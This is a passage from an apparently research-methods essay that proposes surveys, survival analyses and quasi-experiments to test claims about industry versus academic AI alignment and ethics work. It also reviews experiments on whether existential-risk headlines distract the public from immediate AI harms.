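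With 389 papers per sector, the margin of error on the gap would be about seven percentage points either way. Finding no gap would rule out a ten-point lead for companies. If that finding held under both definitions, it would count against the first claim. An observed lead of four points would be inconclusive, since the true figure could be anything from minus three to eleven. If companies led only under the broad definition, the saying would be roughly right about safety but wrong about alignment.

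### A survey of working time

To measure work that stays inside a company, a team would have to ask a random sample of people how they divided their working time last month. It would draw university researchers from staff lists and company employees from lists the companies supply, or from professional profiles if a company refuses. Sampling from published papers would miss the people who don't publish, whom the survey is meant to reach.

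The sample should include product engineers as well as researchers. Olson counted 3.4% of staff at four AI companies as full-time safety staff. If everyone else at those companies spent 2% of their time on safety, the total time spent on safety would rise by more than half. Headcounts could easily miss ethics work in the same way. For example, a count of ethics staff would leave out an engineer at a lender who spends two days a month checking whether a model gives women lower credit limits.

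Because "safety" and "ethics" mean different things to different people, respondents would report how they divided a month's work among plainly described tasks, such as "testing whether a product works equally well for different groups of people". The team would then sort these tasks into subjects, using the definitions from the first study. It would spread the survey over a year, because people's work is unusual in the month before a product launch or a conference deadline.

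For each activity, respondents would also say whether the results were already public, likely to become public or meant to stay internal. Their answers would help estimate how much of each field's work companies and universities publish, which nobody has measured. Suppose half of companies' alignment time leads to a paper but only a tenth of their ethics time does, while universities publish equal proportions of both. Paper counts would then overstate the ratio of alignment to ethics work fivefold for companies but not for universities.

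Secrecy is the main obstacle, as it was for Ali and colleagues' interviews. Questions about broad activities and hours, with no project names, are easier to answer, and the companies should never see individual replies. Respondents would also need an option for work they can't describe. The team could calculate the result twice, first counting all of that time as alignment and then all of it as ethics. If the ranking of industry and academia changed between the two calculations, the survey would not have settled the question.

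Staffing records would help correct for people who don't reply. Suppose alignment specialists are 3% of a company's staff, and 20% of them reply but only 5% of their colleagues do. The specialists would then make up 11% of the replies. With confidential records of team sizes, researchers could detect the error and weight each group correctly. They would still need both sources, because records miss part-time work.

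The first claim would be wrong about effort if company staff spent no larger a share of their alignment and ethics time on alignment than university staff did. If papers still showed a large gap, the popular saying would be true only of what each sector publishes.

### Following the same events through four disciplines

To test the second claim, a team would choose several AI developments with clear dates, such as the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024. It would look for papers about each development in philosophy, law, economics and computer science, covering the same number of months after each one. It would exclude papers whose authors only used ChatGPT as a tool.

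For each paper, the team would record when a draft first became public and when a journal accepted the paper. The time from the event to the draft shows how quickly scholars responded, and the time from draft to acceptance mostly shows how quickly journals worked. The team could find drafts on PhilArchive for philosophy, SSRN for law, working-paper series for economics and arXiv for computer science. Some philosophers post a paper only after a journal has accepted it, so the team would have to ask a sample of authors when they completed their drafts.

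Many drafts will still be waiting for acceptance when the study ends. The study would underestimate journals' delays if it left these drafts out, and overestimate them if it counted the drafts as failures. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, includes each draft for as long as it was followed.

Suppose the study covers 100 drafts, 50 posted two years before it ends and 50 posted one year before. If journals accept 20 from each group within a year of posting, the chance that a draft is still unaccepted after a year is 60%. Of the 60 left, 30 are recent, so the team has no data on their second year. If journals accept 15 of the 30 older ones in that year, the chance that a draft unaccepted after one year is still unaccepted after two is 50%. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that a draft is unaccepted after two years,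 so an estimated 70% are accepted by then. A simple count would give 55%, because journals had accepted only 55 of the 100 drafts when the study ended.

The method assumes that recent papers will fare like older ones. This assumption could fail if reviewers tire of ChatGPT papers, or if AI-written submissions slow journals down. Authors also abandon some drafts, so the team should report what proportion journals have accepted after one, two and three years, rather than an average for all drafts.

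Detecting a 50% difference between two disciplines in the monthly chance of acceptance would take about 190 accepted papers in total. Philosophy may not have produced enough papers on any single development, in which case the team would have to pool several developments.

Data on drafts leave out scholars who haven't written anything yet, so the team could also measure how long each journal takes to publish its first article on a development. If a journal has published none by the end of the study, the team would record its time to publication as unfinished, as with the unaccepted drafts. A fair comparison has to account for size, because a journal that publishes 200 articles a year has more chances to include an early one than a journal that publishes 30.

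The second claim would fail if philosophers produced drafts about as soon as lawyers and economists did. If their drafts were prompt but acceptance took longer, the journals would be responsible for the delay. Computer science would be the benchmark for the fastest possible response, so finding that philosophers were slower than computer scientists would not support the claim. Adding an event unrelated to AI, such as the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, would show whether philosophers are slow to respond to AI in particular or to new events in general.

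### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

None of these studies would test the Distraction Argument, the claim that attention to existential risk comes at the expense of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of it on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

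Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, either about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

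Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If this reading had also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the difference in those ratings between the group that read about existential threats and the control group.

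| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not (p = 0.051) |
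| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would look significant by chance even if no headline had any effect. Only the drop in perceived impact in the second experiment fits the Distraction Argument, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's result is precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Its participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

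This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, treating the whole claim that existential risks distract from immediate harms as refuted. Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

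The experiments can't show how researchers or funders behave. Like the surveys of researchers, they used ratings, which don't force anyone to choose between problems. A few headlines also have much less influence than years of conferences, job offers and grant calls. Even if headlines did make the public more alarmed about extinction, ethics wouldn't necessarily lose funding, since that alarm could bring new donors to AI research and leave ethics with at least as much money as before.

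### Testing it on researchers and funders

A test would have to measure amounts rather than shares, because one area's share can fall simply because the other grew. For example, if a field spends $70 million on safety and $30 million on ethics, and a new donor adds $20 million for safety, the ethics share drops from 30% to 25% although ethics funding is still $30 million.

One study could follow researchers who move from a university to a company, and compare each with a similar colleague who stayed, for three years before and after the move. If those who moved gained ten hours a week of alignment work compared with those who stayed, and lost two hours of ethics work and eight hours of other research, the displacement rate would be 0.2, meaning that each extra hour of alignment work displaced 12 minutes of ethics work. A rate near one would support the Distraction Argument for these researchers,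 and a rate near zero would count against it. The same data would show whether employers change what people study or hire people who already study it.

People often change jobs because they want to change subject, so the team should check whether the two groups' subjects were already diverging before the move. It could also look separately at people who had less choice about when they left, such as those whose fixed-term contract ended or whose company closed their team. Papers from the first year in a new job mostly report work from the old one, so records of working time would be better evidence than publications.

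A second test could use changes in funders' priorities. Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its safety commitments between 2024 and 2025, and some of the university researchers it supports presumably worked on fairness or other subjects before. A team could compare applicants who narrowly won a safety grant with applicants who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be much alike. The grants drew effort away from ethics if the winners then did less ethics work than the others, but not if they cut back only on ordinary machine learning.

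That comparison covers only the people who apply. To see whether ethics loses money overall, the team would also have to follow a foundation that funded both subjects and then moved towards alignment, and find out whether its former ethics grantees replaced the lost income. If a laboratory loses $500,000 from that foundation and raises $400,000 from others, its net loss is $100,000, which the foundation's accounts would not show.
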